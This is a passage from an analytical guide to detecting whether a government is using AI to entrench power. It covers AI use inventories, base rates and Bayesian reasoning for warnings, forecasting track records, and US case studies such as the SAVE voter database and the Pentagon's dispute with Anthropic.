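The most convenient source in the United States is the AI use inventory, a public list of an agency's AI systems. The AI in Government Act of 2020 and a White House budget office memo require agencies to publish an inventory at least once a year, according to the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory*. Peterson cites similar instruments in other countries: Canada's directive on automated decisions, a British transparency standard and a Dutch register of algorithms.

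On 14 April 2026 the budget office published a combined US inventory of 3,611 active or planned AI uses. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports growth of 70 percent, while Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 105 percent. The figures differ because they start from different totals. Global Government Forum compares the new inventory with 1,757 uses in 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives about 2,133 for that year, which implies growth of about 69 percent.

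The total is a poor measure of risk on either basis. Agencies were operating or testing only 1,818 of the uses, and FedScoop reports that they had already retired about 9 percent. Agencies classed 445 as high-impact, but GovExec (2026) reports that 215 of those were at Veterans Affairs, including software that summarizes clinical data. A large hospital system can therefore add more to the count than a small police unit with a far more dangerous tool.

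A better place to start is the 110 systems that are presumed high-impact under the rules but that agencies declared were not. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) found them when it rebuilt the official data. There is about one such exemption for every four systems classed as high-impact. Many of the exemptions may be justified, but an observer can read the descriptions and ask the agencies for their reasons, beginning with law enforcement and immigration.

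The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which would matter most in a sudden power grab. It also puts common commercial AI tools in a separate category with less individual reporting. This makes sense for a program that only drafts emails, but a general chatbot can also sort staff by their opinions, and the inventory entry might look the same for either use.

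Agencies also make mistakes in their AI inventories. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 update or correct theirs. More recently, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) found that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had not met even the minimal standards set by the Trump administration.

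An inventory of datasets could help an observer look for merged databases. US agencies had a deadline at the end of September 2026 for several requirements on such public inventories, according to FedScoop's *A government data policy deadline is nearing* (2026). But an inventory does not necessarily show which datasets an agency has linked, so the observer still needs the data-sharing agreements.

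### Contracts, staff records and audits

Procurement records appear early and are hard to falsify completely, because the supplier has to know what to build and expects to be paid. Their main gap is software that nobody bought separately. Government institutions built SlimmeCheck and Lavender themselves, so a search for contracts to buy finished systems could have missed two of the six systems in the cross-regime study. Classified purchases, free trials and AI features added to existing software leave similar gaps.

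Workforce records show whether legal and oversight posts are disappearing, but only if they list posts by function. An agency that reports losing 10 percent of its staff may have lost 40 percent of its lawyers. Staff records also leave out contractors, and a post listed as filled may be held by an acting official who can easily be replaced. The observer should compare the number of oversight staff with the number of automated decisions, because ten inspectors who once checked 1,000 cases may now face 100,000.

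Audits provide details that agencies would rather not publish. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the IRS's inspector general found inconsistent tracking of data quality checks for high-impact AI. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), also from FedScoop, reports that another inspector general told the Small Business Administration that month to classify its high-impact uses better and set up an AI governance board. Poor records are a common administrative failing, so they are weak evidence of entrenchment. It is mildly reassuring that both watchdogs could publish their criticism.

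Peterson's model predicts that after a change of government, heavily automated agencies will take more actions that pass internal review but provoke public dispute. Auditors could look for such actions, and for internal records showing that officials repeatedly reworded a proposal until the system approved it. Peterson also expects governments to reverse only part of an AI expansion that they began in a crisis. Observers can check this by listing emergency systems and reviewing them a year after the emergency ends. These predictions are untested, and officials also redraft proposals for good reasons.

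### Courts, insiders and suppliers

Court dockets contain some of the most reliable descriptions of government systems, because officials can face penalties for lying to a judge. Entries are also dated, so an observer can see whether an agency acted before or after an order. But people sue only if they know something has happened to them and can afford a lawyer. Someone whose permit application failed may never learn that software rejected it. Secret evidence and sealed settlements also leave gaps in the public record.

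Whistleblowers can reveal what no public record contains, but even an excellent source can pass on something third-hand, so the Defense Intelligence Agency advises analysts to judge the source separately from the information. The EPA claim, for example, reportedly passed from political appointees to managers. Reuters heard it from its sources, and Brookings then cited Reuters. If ten more articles repeat the claim, an observer still has only one original report. An account from a second employee who had used the software would add much more evidence.

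AI suppliers know what their government customers ask for, and some publish usage rules or reports on official requests. These documents are most useful for detecting pressure to remove limits. They don't cover models that a government runs on its own computers, and companies that want the next contract have a reason to stay quiet. An observer should therefore compare a supplier's public rules with the terms in its government contracts. The supplier or the agency should be able to explain any difference.

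### When missing data is a sign

Every government has gaps in its records, and most of them mean little. A gap is a possible warning sign if the government used to publish the information or is legally required to, the information concerns a power the leader could use against opponents, and officials give no credible explanation for the gap.

The late US inventories for 2025 do not meet this standard, because a government shutdown explains the delay and the information did appear. Agencies had to submit the inventories by 4 November and publish them by 2 December, but the first deadline fell during the shutdown, as FedScoop reported. Agencies began publishing them in January.

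The shortcomings at Homeland Security deserve more attention because the department has coercive powers and failed to meet standards set by its own administration. Carelessness is still a plausible explanation, but it would become less plausible if the department corrected its entries for office software and still left out the tools its agents use to find people.

The inventory leaves out the Defense Department, which creates a large gap in the data but does not show that anything has changed recently. The observer should mark the military indicators as unknown, because a lack of records is not evidence that nothing is wrong. A new exemption for a civilian police agency would be a much stronger warning sign.

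New rules can also gradually create gaps in government records. In August 2026, the US National Archives advised that AI use for "personal convenience" is not subject to recordkeeping rules (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). This seems reasonable when an official asks a chatbot to tidy up private notes, but it would be a warning sign if agencies began to treat drafts of enforcement decisions as personal convenience too.

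In the cross-regime study, information about how developers had designed and tested the systems was often missing in both democracies and autocracies, partly because companies protect their technology. Information about oversight and safeguards was scarcer for the Chinese and Russian systems and for Lavender than for the others. Six cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that an observer should worry more about a government that will not say who can inspect the system or switch it off than about a company that hides its code.

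Governments can also change a record after publishing it. The EPA first published its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* on 10 February 2026 and later replaced the main file with one dated 4 May. Such revisions are often corrections, but only someone who saved the February file can see what changed. Observers should keep dated copies of every inventory, contract and staffing report, and a calendar of when the next ones are due.

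## Decide how much evidence makes a warning

An observer who keeps dated copies of government records will eventually find one of the ten indicators in them. How worrying that is depends on the indicator and on the base rate, which is how often power grabs occur among comparable governments in a year. Power grabs are so rare that most warnings based on a single indicator will be wrong, even if the indicator is a good one.

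### How often it happens

The base rate is the number of events divided by the number of country-years (one country observed for one year). Goldsmith lists 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022. With an average of about 150 independent countries, that period contains about 11,000 country-years, so the rate is roughly 1 percent a year. Baturo and Tolstrup list 495 incumbent takeovers from 1918 to 2019. There were far fewer countries before 1945, so a reasonable estimate for the whole period is 12,000 country-years, or a rate of about 4 percent a year.

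These totals of country-years are approximate, but the choice of what to count affects the rate more. The 495 takeovers involve only 279 leaders, so counting each leader once lowers the rate to about 2.3 percent. That rate is better for judging whether a leader will begin a takeover. A leader who has already taken one step is probably much more likely than average to take another, so neither rate fits that case well.

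Both lists include autocracies, but the rate of self-coups may not be much lower in democracies alone. Chin and Wright count 46 attempts by elected leaders in 80 years. If the world had about 60 democracies in an average year, that is also about 1 percent per democracy per year.

An observer who gives a probability should also say what period it covers. If the risk stayed the same every year, a 1 percent annual risk would become about 4 percent over a four-year term, and a 4 percent annual risk would become about 15 percent.

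### What one indicator adds, and what a second adds

Suppose an indicator appears in 80 percent of governments attempting a takeover and 10 percent of the others. Nobody has measured these rates for any of the ten indicators, and a real indicator could easily be less accurate.

At a base rate of 1 percent, 1,000 country-years contain 10 true cases. The indicator appears in 8 of them and in 99 of the other 990 country-years, so 8 of the 107 warnings, or about 7 percent, are right. At a base rate of 4 percent, 32 warnings are true and 96 are false, so 25 percent are right.

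The same calculation is quicker with odds. A base rate of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99. The indicator is eight times as common in true cases, so the odds become 8 to 99. If the observer then finds a second indicator that is three times as common in true cases, and independent of the first, the odds become 24 to 99, a probability of about 20 percent. At the higher base rate, the odds after both indicators are even, a probability of 50 percent.

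Two indicators are independent here if governments with the first are no more likely than others to have the second, both among governments that are attempting a takeover and among those that are not. Indicators often don't meet this condition. For example, a hiring freeze can leave an agency with fewer lawyers and also with nobody who has time to stop an automated decision.

Suppose the second indicator appears in 60 percent of true cases and 20 percent of innocent ones, which makes it three times as common in true cases. Among governments that show the first indicator, suppose the second appears in 60 percent of true cases and 40 percent of innocent ones. Within that group, it is only one and a half times as common in true cases, so it adds much less evidence.

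| Evidence | Chance of a true case at a 1% base rate | Chance of a true case at a 4% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4% |
| One indicator | 7% | 25% |
| A second, independent indicator | 20% | 50% |
| A second indicator that often shares the first one's innocent cause | 11% | 33% |
| A second indicator that always appears with the first | 7% | 25% |

A warning should therefore combine indicators with different innocent explanations. A hiring freeze could explain missing lawyers and overworked reviewers, but not a contract that puts the president's instructions above the law.

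Waiting for two indicators also means missing some true cases. In the example with independent indicators, only 48 percent of true cases show both, so an observer who warned only when both appeared would miss more than half.

A long list of indicators creates the opposite problem because it produces more false alarms. If each of ten independent indicators appears in 10 percent of innocent governments, about 65 percent of innocent governments will show at least one, so showing a single indicator is close to normal. Only about 7 percent will show three or more, although shared causes such as budget cuts would raise that figure.

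### How well statistical forecasts have done

The best-documented test of this kind of forecasting comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) tried to identify countries two years before a civil war, a mass killing by the state or an "adverse regime change". Most of these regime changes were large shifts from democracy towards authoritarian rule.

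The researchers compared 117 outbreaks of instability with 351 stable cases from the same regions and years. They tried many explanations, including inequality, ethnic diversity and oil, and kept only four: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities. More complicated methods, including neural networks, did not do substantially better.

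They then forecast each year from 1995 to 2004 using only earlier data, as an analyst at the time would have done. In the table, a country gets a warning in any year it ranks in the riskiest fifth.

| | Instability followed | No instability followed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 233 |
| No warning | 3 | 992 |

The model predicted 86 percent of the outbreaks and correctly classified 81 percent of the stable cases. But only 18 of its 251 warnings were right, or about 7 percent, the same as in the example with one indicator. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because an analyst who always predicted stability would have been right 98 percent of the time while missing every outbreak.

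The base rate also explains why a model can perform much better in development than in use. In the matched samples, where a quarter of the cases were outbreaks, instability followed in 87 percent of the cases the model ranked in the riskiest tenth. In the test on all countries, the riskiest tenth contained 14 outbreaks in about 125 country-years, or 11 percent.

The warnings were still useful, because a country with one had about four times the average risk, while a country without one had a risk of only 0.3 percent. Some false alarms may have been early rather than wrong, since the test counted only instability that began exactly two years later. The model was nearly as accurate with four-year-old data, at 75 percent, which suggests that it is better at identifying fragile countries than at predicting when instability will begin.

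Partial democracies with factionalism, where rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all, were the most fragile. Their odds of instability were more than 30 times those of otherwise similar full autocracies. No single indicator is likely to make that much difference, so an observer should start from the base rate for similar countries when one is available. Critics objected that the data on factionalism partly recorded political violence, which would make the forecast circular. When Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of violence and protest, the result hardly changed.

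The model may have become less reliable. PoliSciData's *Political Instability Prediction Model's Accuracy Declined After 2004* summarizes a later test that found a significant fall in accuracy, only part of which the Arab uprisings could explain. The causes of instability seem to have changed. A government relying on AI instead of officials would be another such change, so an indicator that worked in the past might not work for that government.

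Forecasts built on V-Dem's data are closer to the subject because they cover regime changes and exclude civil wars. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* estimated each country's risk in 2022–2023 of an "adverse regime transition", a fall of at least one step on a four-step scale from liberal democracy to closed autocracy. *Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) put the base rate at roughly 4 percent over any two years and reported good accuracy for a combination of several models. But at that base rate, a model with the Task Force's hit rate and false-alarm rate would be right in only about 16 percent of its warnings.

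Annual forecasts are also slow compared with a self-coup. Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* presents models that make monthly forecasts of breakdowns in general and of four specific types. Monthly forecasts could give an observer more time to react, but the base rate is even lower for a month than for a year.

### How well experts and forecasting tournaments have done

People who forecast from judgment can use evidence that no dataset contains, such as a leaked contract. Their record is mixed, but some have forecast well. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored more than 1,500 forecasts that one intelligence unit made over about six years. The analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and their probabilities largely matched how often the events happened.

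Political scientists have done less well on US democracy. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked their predictions about 69 harmful events, such as deadly violence over an election result. On average, they gave these events a 45 percent probability, but only 22 percent happened. In October 2024 the gap was wider, at 44 percent against 11 percent.

Little found that taking the median of many experts improved the forecasts, and that lowering that median to correct for the experts' past pessimism improved them further. He scored forecasts by their mean squared error, which is 0 for perfect foresight and 0.25 for someone who always answers 50 percent. Individual experts scored 0.20, the median 0.17, and the corrected median 0.10. The correction would probably help less with new events, because Little seems to have derived it from the same 69 events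 he tested it on.

The correction matters most for mid-range forecasts. In November 2024 the median expert gave a 70 percent chance that Donald Trump would create a board to review generals and admirals for removal, which the correction reduced to 41 percent. Strong agreement among experts deserves more weight. Of the 16 events with a median above 75 percent, 13 happened, compared with one of the 40 with a median below 50 percent.

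The *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025), a newer tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, opened with 39 questions about possible threats to democratic institutions and $10,000 in prizes. Its organizers worked out which of the events had happened in 2021–2024, so forecasters have a recent base rate for each question to compare with the present. The index is the average probability across all the questions, so it gives every event the same weight, however serious. The individual questions are therefore more informative than the average.

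By July 2026, 11 of the 37 events that the tournament tracked for 2025–2026 had occurred, according to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). Since 2017, Bright Line Watch, whose surveys Little used, has asked political scientists and the public to rate US democracy. The political scientists' average rating in July was 60 out of 100. Human forecasters on Metaculus predicted that it would fall to 51 by the end of the year, and two AI forecasting systems predicted 56. The forecasters were predicting political scientists' ratings, so even perfect accuracy would not prove that they can foresee a power grab.

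### An index of exposure to AI

None of these forecasts measures AI. Researchers tried to do so with a pilot index, released in August 2026, that scores 27 countries on how exposed they are to democratic backsliding that AI makes worse. It combines 29 indicators about AI with 88 about the general health of a democracy. The indicators fall under five headings: economic inequality, the information environment, divisions among elites, state capacity and polarization.

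A higher score means less exposure. Denmark scores highest, at 86.2, and China lowest, at 28.6. The top ten are all liberal democracies, partly because of the design. Three quarters of the indicators are not about AI, and the researchers included them so that an autocracy would score worse than a democracy with the same AI capability.

The ranking also depends on how one averages the scores for the five headings. New Zealand is 10th with an ordinary average but 19th with a geometric average, which penalizes a country more for one weak result. Suppose one country scores 90 on four headings and 30 on polarization, while another scores 76 on all five. The first country ranks higher on the ordinary average (78 to 76) but lower on the geometric average (72 to 76). Neither method is wrong. The ordinary average assumes that strong institutions can make up for severe polarization, and nobody knows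 how far they can. The ranking almost always stayed stable when the researchers changed other choices, such as the weights.

For someone watching a sitting government, the index's most serious gap is that it leaves out AI inside the executive branch. Its state capacity heading covers whether regulation can keep up with AI and technology companies. A president could put most of the civil service under one AI system without changing the country's score much. The researchers acknowledge this gap and say such scenarios are hard to measure.

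The index also skips any indicator for which a country has no data, so a government might improve its score if it stops publishing an unflattering figure. The index is too new for anyone to have compared its scores with later events, so an observer cannot convert a score into a probability. For now it may help an organization decide which countries to study, but it cannot show that a takeover has begun.

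### Why the 23 percent estimate is not a base rate

In the Forethought post of November 2026, nonplus estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will control humanity's future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and obeys its controllers. Heads of government account for most of the risk. The two leading routes are an alliance between an elected leader and an AI company, and an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI.

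An observer can't use the 23 percent estimate in place of the 1 or 4 percent. A base rate comes from counting past events among comparable governments, and the outcome in this estimate has never happened. The estimate also covers the whole world for the 74 years left in the century. Spread evenly, it would be about 0.35 percent a year, and there is no reason to expect the risk to be even. The estimate is also about control of humanity's future, which is different from entrenchment. A president who takes over the courts and stays for 20 years would be clearly entrenched without having that control.

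Such estimates are more useful for thinking about how bad a missed case could be. Someone who finds the 23 percent even roughly plausible has reason to investigate weaker signs than the historical record alone would justify, but not to overstate those signs when reporting them.

### Raters who take sides

The arithmetic works only if observers would record the same facts whichever party was in power. Americans judge their democracy differently depending on whether their own party is in power. In July 2026, Republicans rated US democracy 59 out of 100 and Democrats rated it 50, according to Bright Line Watch. The gap had been 15 points or more in some surveys a few months earlier. 25 percent of Republicans said elections were free of pervasive fraud, down from 50 percent in February 2025, as Trump kept making unsupported claims of fraud.

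People's memories also change. Democrats rated democracy at 62 in 2024, but now give that year a 52. Asking people whether things have become worse may therefore mainly show how they feel about the current president, so ratings recorded at the time are better evidence.

Experts are less partisan in their answers about elections, but they are not free of bias. Little found that the experts with the lowest opinion of US democracy also made the most pessimistic forecasts, which were only slightly better than chance. But in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues examined 19 waves of surveys and did not find the kind of expert bias that Little and Meng had suggested as a cause of falling democracy ratings.

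These findings are compatible if experts are too pessimistic in general but have not become more so. Their ratings would then be somewhat too low but would still show real changes. Across Little's surveys, experts rated US democracy at 65 on average, while those whose forecasts were neither too pessimistic nor too optimistic rated it at 70. This supports that reading, because the five-point gap is much smaller than the 14-point fall in the average rating, from 67 to 53, between November 2024 and April 2025.

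The simplest protection against partisan bias in the ten indicators is to have people with different politics code the same documents separately, with the names of the leader and party removed where possible. If they disagree about whether a contract puts the leader above the law, the observer should publish the clause and the disagreement. Applying the list to the previous government also helps. If an observer counts this president's merged database as a warning sign but not the last president's, the observer should be able to point to a difference in the rules for searching them.

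### Governments that know the list

A published list lets others check the observer's work, but it also shows a government what to hide. An official could, for example, split one large AI contract into several small ones. Peterson's model implies that people inside a government can learn to stay just within the rules.

An indicator becomes less useful in two ways when governments attempting a takeover learn to conceal it. Suppose the indicator in the earlier example now appears in 40 percent of true cases instead of 80. At a base rate of 4 percent, the chance that a warning is right falls from 25 to 14 percent. The absence of the indicator also becomes less reassuring, because it reduces the risk from 4 percent to only 2.7 percent, rather than to about 0.9 percent.

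Observers can limit this by publishing the definitions but not which offices or decisions they will check next. A sudden improvement should be checked again if it appears only in the figure on the list. If the number of named reviewers doubles but they still stop no decisions, the agency may have changed little except its paperwork.

Opponents can manipulate the list as well. A party that wants to discredit the government could describe every software purchase as a loyalty test, or bring weak lawsuits to make enforcement look targeted. Observers should hold opposition leaks to the same standard as ministry denials.

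### Set the threshold by the cost of each mistake

A false alarm wastes investigators' time and can damage officials who were only trying to clear a backlog. The government can also cite it to discredit the next warning, so later false alarms do more harm than the first. A missed case can do far more harm than a false alarm, because once a leader controls the courts and the security forces, the people who might have acted on a later warning may no longer have the power to.

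If missing a true case is M times as bad as raising a false alarm, a warning is worth giving when the probability that the government is using AI to concentrate power exceeds 1/(M + 1).

| A missed case is | Warn when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| As bad as a false alarm | 50% |
| 4 times as bad | 20% |
| 20 times as bad | About 5% |

Warnings that could do more harm need stronger evidence. A request to see a contract does little harm if the suspicion proves wrong, so one good indicator and a 7 percent probability may be enough. A public accusation that a president is planning a self-coup could frighten investors, provoke violence or ruin the accuser's credibility, so it needs much stronger evidence than two indicators that a hiring freeze could explain.

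A precise probability can hide the guesswork behind it. If the observer is unsure whether an indicator is three or eight times as common in true cases as in false ones, the probability that a case is true could be anywhere from 11 to 25 percent at a 4 percent base rate. Publishing that range, with the base rate and the period it covers, is more honest than publishing a single figure.

Observers should also say in advance what would count as a wrong forecast, and check afterwards. Cincotta (2021) did this in *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy* with forecasts for 2010 to 2020. He and a colleague had begun the forecasts at the US National Intelligence Council in 2007, using little more than population projections. The forecasts were surprisingly accurate overall but overestimated liberalization, in a decade when democracy was mostly in retreat. The experts in Little's study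 made the opposite mistake, so observers cannot assume that every forecast needs the same correction.

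## Judge three governments with the same list

The United States, Hungary and Estonia are hard to rate for different reasons. Evidence is plentiful in the United States, but the government and its critics dispute what it means. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government had weakened the courts and the media long before it used much AI, and it lost power in April 2026. Estonia provides most public services online, so a careless rater could find several warning signs there that mean little.

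An indicator is present if a dated document, a court finding or the government's own statement meets its definition. It is absent only if someone has looked where it would appear and found nothing, or if an effective rule prevents it. Otherwise it is unknown, even if it looks suspicious. The Hungarian verdicts cover Orbán's last year in office, and a rater should start a new list for the government that followed.

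### The US voter database

US Citizenship and Immigration Services runs SAVE, a system that originally checked foreign-born people one at a time to see whether they qualified for certain benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), with help from DOGE, added bulk checks. Officials also linked SAVE to Social Security records and added citizens born in the United States. By April 2026 it had checked more than 60 million voters and flagged 21,000 as possible noncitizens, according to Michigan Public's *Federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (2026).

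That is about one voter in 2,900. When real cases are this rare, even small errors in the records matter. If one citizen in 10,000 had an out-of-date citizenship record, a check of 60 million people would wrongly flag 6,000. The system flagged more than 2,700 Texas voters, including Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became a citizen as a teenager. He lost his registration when he did not answer a letter in time, and got it back after he renewed his passport.

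On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the agencies had no authority to overhaul SAVE and had used citizenship data they knew was unreliable. The agencies had published the required privacy notices only after opponents sued. The department's general counsel replied that the ruling stopped it from dealing with voting by noncitizens. An appeals court then refused to let the system resume while the case continues, according to EPIC's *Appeals Court Rejects Trump Administration Effort to Reinstate SAVE Voter Purge Database* (2026), a press release from one of the groups that sued. The court orders limit the harm, but merged databases still count as present in the United States because the government built the system and still wants to use it.

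Judges also kept the government from getting much of the data it wanted to check. The Justice Department planned to compare states' voter lists with SAVE, but it lost 21 cases in a row over access to them, according to The Standard's *Trump loses 21 straight court battles for state voter rolls*. Steele (2026) found in *Here's What 34 Courts Have Said About the Trump Administration's Attempts* that courts had ruled overwhelmingly against the administration in election cases.

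President Trump turned to Congress, and in June he called passing the SAVE America Act, a bill on voters' citizenship, a "national emergency" (Axios, *Trump hits a wall on voter fraud*, 2026). If Congress authorized the merged database, the main legal objection would disappear, but a rater should keep the verdict because the executive would still decide who could search it.

In October the administration produced a list of suspected noncitizens in California and asked a federal appeals court to make the state set aside up to 20,000 ballots. Two of the three judges were openly sceptical, according to *Trump administration urges appeals court to set aside thousands of California ballots* (Nissenbaum, 2026). On 2 November, the day before the midterm elections, the government took the case to the Supreme Court (*Trump administration asks Supreme Court to intervene in California ballot case*,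 Scripps News, 2026).

How officials compiled the list matters more to a rater than whether they won. They probably disobeyed a court order if they used the overhauled SAVE after June, but not if they used another source that they could lawfully search. The number of ballots is one reason to ask which source they used. At SAVE's national rate, California's roughly 23 million registered voters would produce about 8,000 flags, though the state's unusually large foreign-born population could explain much of the difference.

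### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models under a policy that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

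In February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said the department had other suppliers and that they "would never hold any veto power" over it. When Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for companies that might sabotage or spy on military systems, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

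The government's explanation is reasonable for the clause itself. Elected leaders, not companies, should decide how an army fights, and the clause does not put the president above the law. It meets only the second half of the indicator, the removal of a supplier's limits. How much that removal matters depends on who decides what is lawful. Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. If so, "any lawful use" could allow a lot that legislators never considered.

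The limits were also weaker than they might seem from the dispute, because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used its models.

The punishment is harder to explain than the clause. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She wrote that the department could choose another supplier, but that its case for calling Anthropic a danger rested on a four-page memo, most of which was written after the fact or has since been abandoned. Days before the ban, Hegseth had suggested using a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security.

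A second court reached the opposite result under a different law. On 25 September, a panel in Washington upheld the other supply-chain designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a restricted model might shut down during an operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

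Lin's ruling struck down only one of the two designations of Anthropic as a risk. Afterward, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk, the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. A rater who read only the headline would probably mistake the announcement for defiance of a court.

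The case also shows that a remedy can come too late. According to MeriTalk, Michael had said in June that the department was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology. Other suppliers have seen a competitor lose its government business for refusing two uses. They may now accept terms they would once have resisted, and there would be no written record of the reason.

### Staff, watchdogs and immigration enforcement

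In April 2025, Reuters reported on AI monitoring of staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). KSL's version, *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, gives more detail than later summaries. Two people said the monitoring covered Microsoft Teams, and a third said it looked for "anti-Trump or anti-Musk language". Reuters could not confirm that anyone had switched the software on.

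In that article, the EPA said it was not using AI "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with ...", but did not directly say whether it was monitoring staff. This is narrower than the flat denial others have quoted, so it is unknown whether the agency used AI to screen staff for loyalty. If managers repeated the warning to their staff, it may have made people more careful about what they wrote, even if the software never ran.

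DOGE was also gaining access to more information about federal employees. Rogelberg (2025), in *DOGE's access to the payroll system of 276,000 federal employees*, reported experts' concern that this access would give the government "unprecedented power and control" over people's information. Payroll data has many innocent uses, and access to it does not show that anyone searched it for opponents.

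Two changes to the federal civilian workforce did not require AI. By the government's count, more than 300,000 people left in 2025 and far fewer joined. In February 2026, the personnel office completed a rule that lets the president move about 50,000 policy-related posts into a category whose employees have no right to appeal a dismissal. The administration says the rule makes officials accountable to the elected president, while critics say it makes it riskier for officials to refuse orders.

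Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It’s Time to Worry About DOGE’s AI Plans*, warned that if AI replaced officials, future presidents could change what the government does "at the press of a button". The early evidence is more modest. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot*, describes a chatbot introduced for some federal workers while DOGE was cutting jobs. A chatbot that drafts emails does not take over the work of a lawyer who has left, although it may help a smaller office manage without one.

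The loss of watchdogs and the growth of AI coincide most clearly at DHS. In March 2025 the department moved to close its civil rights office and two ombudsman's offices, saying they obstructed immigration enforcement. After a lawsuit, it kept some of their functions with far fewer staff. Over the same year its immigration agency, ICE, hired thousands of officers and bought new software. A need to save money cannot explain cuts to oversight in a department that was hiring so quickly, so this indicator is present at DHS.

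ICE's new tools included ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to deport and tracking who has left, which Palantir supplied under a contract worth about $30 million. Agents also received Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people by their faces. The government says such tools help officers find people who are in the country unlawfully. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE had told the committee that an officer may ignore a person's birth certificate if the app indicates that the person is not a citizen.

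If "may" means that officers can also ignore the app, they can still stop a mistaken arrest. But if supervisors punish officers who ignore it, those officers have no real discretion. The app's manual and any disciplinary records would show which is true. Without them, the verdict on whether anyone can refuse is unknown.

### The task force and the midterms

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the members include Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. According to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*,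 it also reports to the vice president and the treasury secretary.

Governments often set up bodies like this, and its stated tasks include talking to consumers, religious organizations and companies. It would become a sign of central control if it could decide which AI systems agencies buy or what instructions those systems follow. The February order against Anthropic, a single social media post directing every agency to drop the supplier, is better evidence of how much control the president already has, though Lin later blocked it.

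The indicator also requires the other branches to have clearly weaker models than the executive. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration agreed to offer Claude to all three branches, which is evidence against a gap at that time. Nobody seems to have published a comparison since the ban, so the status of central control is unknown.

Voters then provided the strongest check. Republicans lost heavily on 3 November. Democrats will hold at least 54 Senate seats and about 256 House seats in January, according to CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates as Trump orders DOJ probe* (2026). Democrats had prepared for dozens of ways Trump might try to undermine the election. The day after the vote, Trump said he would accept the results, as News From The States' *Trump accepts the blue tsunami, despite months of election legal battles, threats* (2026) reported.

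This is good evidence that the federal government did not control the election, but weaker evidence about the executive branch, where elections do not directly change who runs the software. Within days, Trump ordered the Justice Department to investigate impeachment threats and replaced the chief of staff to whom the AI task force reported with Stephen Miller, a longtime aide. Both actions belong on the separate list of ordinary political signs unless AI turns out to have been involved.

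| Indicator | Dated evidence | Government's explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can refuse | Face-recognition app for immigration agents, 2025 | Officers can identify people faster | Unknown |
| Leader above law | "Any lawful use" order for defence AI, January 2026 | Companies should not veto military decisions | Present, for supplier limits only |
| Fewer lawyers and watchdogs | DHS cuts three oversight offices, March 2025 | The offices obstructed enforcement | Present at DHS |
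| Loyalty screening | Reports from the EPA, April 2025 | The agency denies using AI in personnel decisions with DOGE | Unknown |
| Merged databases | SAVE ruling, June 2026 | Noncitizens must not vote | Present, but blocked |
| Exemption from scrutiny | DOGE resists records requests, March 2025 | It belongs to the president's office, which those laws do not cover | Unknown |
| Central control | AI task force, October 2026 | Agencies need coordination | Unknown |
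| Targeted enforcement | Challenge to California ballots, October 2026 | Only citizens may vote | Unknown |
| Courts ignored or outrun | SAVE checked 60 million voters before the June 2026 ruling | The system is lawful | Unknown |
| Direct command | Order for federal lists of eligible voters, March 2026 | States need accurate lists | Unknown |

Two of the three present verdicts come from the same department and the same campaign against illegal immigration, so they are not independent evidence.

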